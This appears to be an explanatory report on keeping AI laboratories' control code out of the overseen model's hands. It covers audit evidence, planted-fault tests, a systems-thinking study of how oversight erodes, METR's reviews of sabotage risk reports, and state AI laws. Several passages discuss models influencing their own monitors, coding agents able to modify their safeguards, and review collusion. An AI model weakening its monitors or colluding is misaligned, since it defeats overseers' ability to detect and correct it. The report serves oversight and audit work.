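Some threats need a response in less than an hour. If someone is copying model weights out of the company, staff need to cut off access immediately and get approval for the permanent repair afterwards. The rule interferes less with emergency responses if one person can remove permissions and only restoring them requires two people.

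### Adopting the rule alone

A laboratory that adopts the rule on its own takes on extra work that its rivals may avoid. If engineering labour sets the pace, a year-long project takes about 18 days longer when the rule adds 5% to the labour required, and more than five months longer when it adds 45%. Few companies in a close race would accept a five-month delay for long. With a good substitute builder, 18 days is the more realistic figure, and the laboratory could make up some of that time by hiring.

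The pressure would probably weaken the rule gradually, because managers notice the delay every week but not the faults that independent reviewers prevent. They might take a few slow files off the tier 1 list before a launch, or let one reviewer approve what used to need two. Competitors and customers would have no way of noticing. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's August disclosures about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell which laboratories already use controls like these.

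Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. A laboratory could likewise show how much separation slows its work by publishing the share of engineering hours spent on control code and how long changes to that code wait for approval. Neither figure would help a model get past a monitor. If the share were closer to 5% than 45%, other laboratories would have a harder time arguing that separation is too burdensome.

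## Checking that the separation holds

A laboratory that adopts separation of duties also has to show that its staff and models follow it. Much of the evidence already exists, because the release pipeline lists an author and an approver for each change. These records give an auditor good evidence of who approved a change but much weaker evidence of who actually wrote the code.

### The evidence to request

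| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inventory of control code, with past versions | Which files the laboratory means to protect, and which have moved to a lower tier | Controls that nobody thought to list |
| Provenance records for tier 1 changes | Whether an eligible person approved the exact text that the laboratory released | Whether a person submitted a model's text as their own |
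| Exceptions and emergency releases, with start and end dates | How often the rule lapsed, and for how long | Informal exceptions that nobody recorded |
| Reviewer identities, matched to staff records and session logs | Whether an approver also wrote or prompted the change | Whether the approver understood it |
| Results of planted faulty changes, including the misses | Roughly how often reviewers catch faults of that kind | How often they catch other kinds |

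An auditor should check the inventory in both directions. They can go through the list and confirm that each file still does what its entry describes. They can also pick a few controls at random from the running systems, such as an alert channel or an agent's permission check, find every file that can change how each one behaves, and check that those files are listed. The second check is slower but more useful because it can find missing entries. An auditor who had asked what could turn off Anthropic's biological classifiers might have found the flag that did so for almost a year.

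A release check that reports "pass" may be faulty, so the auditor should check the provenance records independently. They should compute the hash of a running program and compare it with the approved hash. They should also get a dated list of the models that staff were using. If model B became an overseen model on 3 April and a record from 20 April lists B as the builder of a filter, the laboratory broke its rule, even if the release check reported "pass".

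The number of records matters too. If the code-hosting system lists 412 merged tier 1 changes and the provenance store holds 397 records, 15 are missing. The cause could be harmless, like the logging fault Jing found, where processes overwrote one another's entries, but the auditor has no evidence about those 15 changes until someone explains the missing records.

Reviewer identities are most informative alongside timestamps. If a reviewer approved 600 lines two minutes after the pull request opened, the auditor has good reason to ask about it, though the reviewer may have read an earlier draft. The auditor could also pick five approved changes and ask each approver to explain, without a model's help, what the change stopped the monitor from seeing.

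### What 300 clean changes prove

Suppose an auditor draws 300 tier 1 changes at random from the past year and finds no violations. If a share *p* of all changes broke the rule, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor found no violations among the 300 changes, so the true violation rate is probably below about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A laboratory that makes 200 such changes a week makes 10,400 a year, so a 1% rate would mean about 100 violations a year. If the auditor had found one violation among the 300, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

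The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If the records show only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%. The records may show far fewer than half of the cases where a person pastes in the overseen model's code and submits it as their own. So a clean sample is decent evidence that the approval bar holds, but poor evidence that the authorship bar does.

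Random sampling also detects habitual violations more reliably than rare, deliberate ones. If five of the 10,400 changes were violations, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 14% of the time. The auditor should therefore read every change to files where one line can do great damage, such as the code owners file and those that set sampling rates or alert routing, and sample the changes to other files.

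### What ten planted faults prove

Provenance records can't show whether reviewers notice bad code. An auditor can measure this by planting faulty changes in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, with a safeguard that stops the changes from reaching a live system.

Suppose reviewers catch 8 out of 10 faults in a test. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The result is therefore consistent with a review process that misses more than half of such faults and with one that misses almost none. Catching 80 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 71% to 87%, but the test would take ten times the work.

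A larger test still wouldn't cover faults unlike the planted ones. Suppose all the planted faults are visible in the changed lines, and reviewers catch 80% of them. Suppose also that half of the real faults depend on code in another file, like the one in the installation filter, and reviewers catch only 10% of those. If they catch 80% of the other half, the true catch rate is 45%. Planting 1,000 more visible faults would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 45%.

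The sample of 300 changes has the same limit. The 1% bound applies only to the set of changes the auditor sampled from, and to violations the auditor knew how to look for. It doesn't cover a command typed directly into a live system, because that command was never recorded as a change. It also doesn't cover next year's changes if the laboratory switches to a new model in January.

Planted faults should vary in kind, and some should copy incidents from other companies. The auditor should keep a set that the laboratory's staff and models never see, and retire each fault after using it. Otherwise reviewers will get better at spotting the test faults without necessarily getting better at review.

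### How separation erodes

These tests look at changes one at a time, but oversight can weaken even when every change follows the rules. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem by applying three safety engineering methods to an AI laboratory that uses coding agents internally. This is the Oxford and SaferAI analysis that Help Net Security covered.

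The laboratory is a generic one that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from companies' safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, and from enacted regulation, filling some gaps with assumptions. They gave it reasonable safeguards, including layered monitoring, human code review and sandboxes for at least some agents, and asked what could still go wrong.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis is a method for checking who takes each control action in a planned system and how they learn whether it worked. It turned up about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents describe four enforcement mechanisms fairly well: access control, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security properties, and sandboxing. But they don't identify who writes the policies these mechanisms enforce, such as who decides which commands an agent may run.

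This is a serious gap for separation of duties, because a laboratory can't show that the overseen model stays out of a job if it can't name who does the job. Carlucci and colleagues add that without someone in charge of the policy, nobody gets feedback on how the policy drifts over many changes, because code review covers each change separately. They also found a named role with authority to approve temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but none with authority to narrow a deployment.

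System-Theoretic Process Analysis looks for hazards by starting from the losses a company wants to avoid and working back to the conditions that could cause them. One of the eight hazards identified using this method is that the system under evaluation influences its own "safety evaluation criteria, monitoring tools, or training data". To avoid this, the laboratory would have to build and maintain those things independently of the model. If the model had already influenced them, the laboratory would have to set them aside until it could rebuild them from independent sources.

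That is strict, and it's closer to barring a model from building its own oversight than to barring it from approving that oversight. Applied literally, it would have required Anthropic to set aside the evaluation tools that Opus 4.6 helped debug and use independently built ones instead.

The account of gradual erosion comes from the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is used to study how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause a failure even when no single part has failed. In the generic laboratory, one set of policies shapes how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code and when monitors raise alerts. Over months, staff grant more permission exceptions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. Pull requests increase while review requirements stay the same. Each adjustment is sensible, but they all respond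 to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety.

A calculation not taken from the paper shows how much this can matter. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes, 0.1% get past all three. If each safeguard drifts to missing 20%, 0.8% get past all three, eight times as many. No single step in that drift would look like a violation, and a sample of 300 changes would show no violations.

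Carlucci and colleagues also describe a faster version of the problem. When a laboratory upgrades its agent, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitors are still calibrated to the old model.

An auditor needs measurements over time to detect erosion. Carlucci and colleagues suggest the share of activity that monitors cover, the delay between an alert and someone acting on it, the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions. An auditor could ask for each figure every quarter and at each model upgrade. Twelve exceptions may be fine, but if all of them are months past their expiry dates, probably nobody is managing them.

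The study has substantial limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They worked from descriptions of how work is supposed to happen, but the method for studying erosion is designed for directly observing how it happens in practice. They have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs at a real laboratory, and they decline to rank the hazards by severity or likelihood. They used language models to generate some of the scenarios. The erosion analysis also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover a model that deliberately works around the controls.

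Most importantly, a company may have internal practices that its public documents don't mention. Every laboratory may have a named owner for its command list and not publish the name. An auditor with internal access could find out in an afternoon by asking who owns each policy and who last changed it.

### What METR was able to check

METR's work with Anthropic is the most detailed example here of what an outside reviewer can see. METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through sabotage.

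METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour. METR could confirm that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred, which gives readers some assurance that nothing else was missing.

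METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and later asked for more detail on some of the answers. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR's follow-up, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor can therefore get a wrong first answer from a company even when no one intends to mislead.

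METR's other checks were more limited. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into training the newer models. It also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of model misbehaviour, but decided against it because those behaviours didn't closely match the ones the monitors were meant to catch.

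METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Opus 4.6 and took about three weeks. METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. It thought that publishing any of them would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

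Some of those answers affected how reliable the evidence was. The risk report stated that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them had first given answers that pointed the other way, and changed them after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured these employees. METR also learned that an automated scan of training tasks for risky incentives had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though staff had done a basic check of those by hand. An auditor of control code should likewise ask for both original and final answers, and for the number of checks that never ran.

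METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But public use is weak evidence about control code, because a weakened internal monitor wouldn't cause a public incident until something else went wrong.

Neither review describes a check of who wrote or approved Anthropic's control code. The 2026 review's recommendations come closest. METR advised Anthropic to have testers try to defeat its review processes, including pull request review. It also advised using several different language models for important reviews, so that one model's blind spot or collusion would matter less. Finally, it recommended a broad analysis of how Anthropic uses AI systems internally and what opportunities for sabotage they have.

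METR's independence had limits too. Under the 2026 agreement, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, although METR was free to disclose that it was reviewing the report. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact only sensitive details. There is no sign that Anthropic abused the veto, since the 2026 process led to just one rewording, on a minor issue, and the published review contains plenty of criticism. An auditor should still refuse such a term, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable reviews a veto has stopped.

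### Internal audit, outside audit and regulators

Companies in other industries often have an internal audit team. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board of directors, so the term doesn't cover every check that employees carry out. The team tells the board how far to trust what the executives report about risk.

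Schuett uses the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line builds and sells the product, the second supports and challenges the first, and internal audit is the third. At an AI laboratory, the engineers who write a monitor would belong to the first line. A safety team that owns the monitor's files would belong to the second, so it shouldn't also audit the approvals it gave.

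Internal auditors can see every record, return each month and plant faults without warning. Schuett suggests that they could check a company's compliance with software security standards, including SLSA, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. The last role is useful for separation of duties because an employee may know that a colleague pastes in code written by the overseen model, even if no log would show it.

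But internal audit slows work down, senior managers can capture it, and its quality depends on the people who do it. Schuett found no sign in public information up to 2024 that frontier developers had an internal audit team, though he notes that they may have had one without disclosing it.

An outside auditor is harder for managers to capture but depends on the company for access. METR's experience suggests that this access can be good where the company chooses to give it and limited elsewhere. Regulators can demand information and impose penalties, but they mostly receive summaries, which won't include details such as a code owner approving 600 lines in two minutes.

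Internal audit could run the planted-fault tests all year, an outside auditor could repeat a sample of them, planting its own faults, and the regulator could require both. Publishing detailed results might expose a monitor's weak points, so Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish only aggregate or redacted figures and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence.

### What the rules require

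California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), the framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". That would include a model weakening its own monitor. But the clause doesn't specify who may write or approve the monitor, and a separate clause on internal governance requires only practices that ensure the company carries out its framework.

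Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, these summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to check for separation. An earlier draft of the law would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to assess whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to the California State Assembly. The enacted law has no such requirement.

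Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's similar one requires these audits.

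LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what an Illinois framework must address: risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and internal use. The list doesn't include who writes control code, though that would fit under internal governance. A compliance audit checks a company against the commitments that bind it. If a laboratory's framework has no rule on who may write a monitor, an auditor could find the laboratory fully compliant even though the overseen model writes its own monitor. A laboratory that wants the audit to cover separation should add such a rule to its framework, so that breaking it would count as a failure.

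Incident reports could also reveal a breach. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California allows 15 days in ordinary cases. These deadlines help only after someone notices an incident, which is less likely if the monitor is broken.

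The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Carlucci and colleagues found no named author for enforcement policies in the material they reviewed, which included both the code and SB 53. Their finding is weaker evidence about the EU, because their reference list includes only the code's chapter on transparency.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the California and EU rules. The framework covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones, where the concern is a model getting around oversight. An auditor should ask which internal models the framework leaves out. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their safeguards and could try to modify them.

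Most safety cases are about deployment, but OpenAI's September 2026 proposal is about safety cases for training. These would have to rely on the monitors and tests in use while the model is still changing, when staff may already be using early versions of it to write code. An auditor should ask for the provenance records of every monitor and test the safety case cites. If the model in training wrote any of them, the laboratory should have someone independent check that tool before relying on its results.
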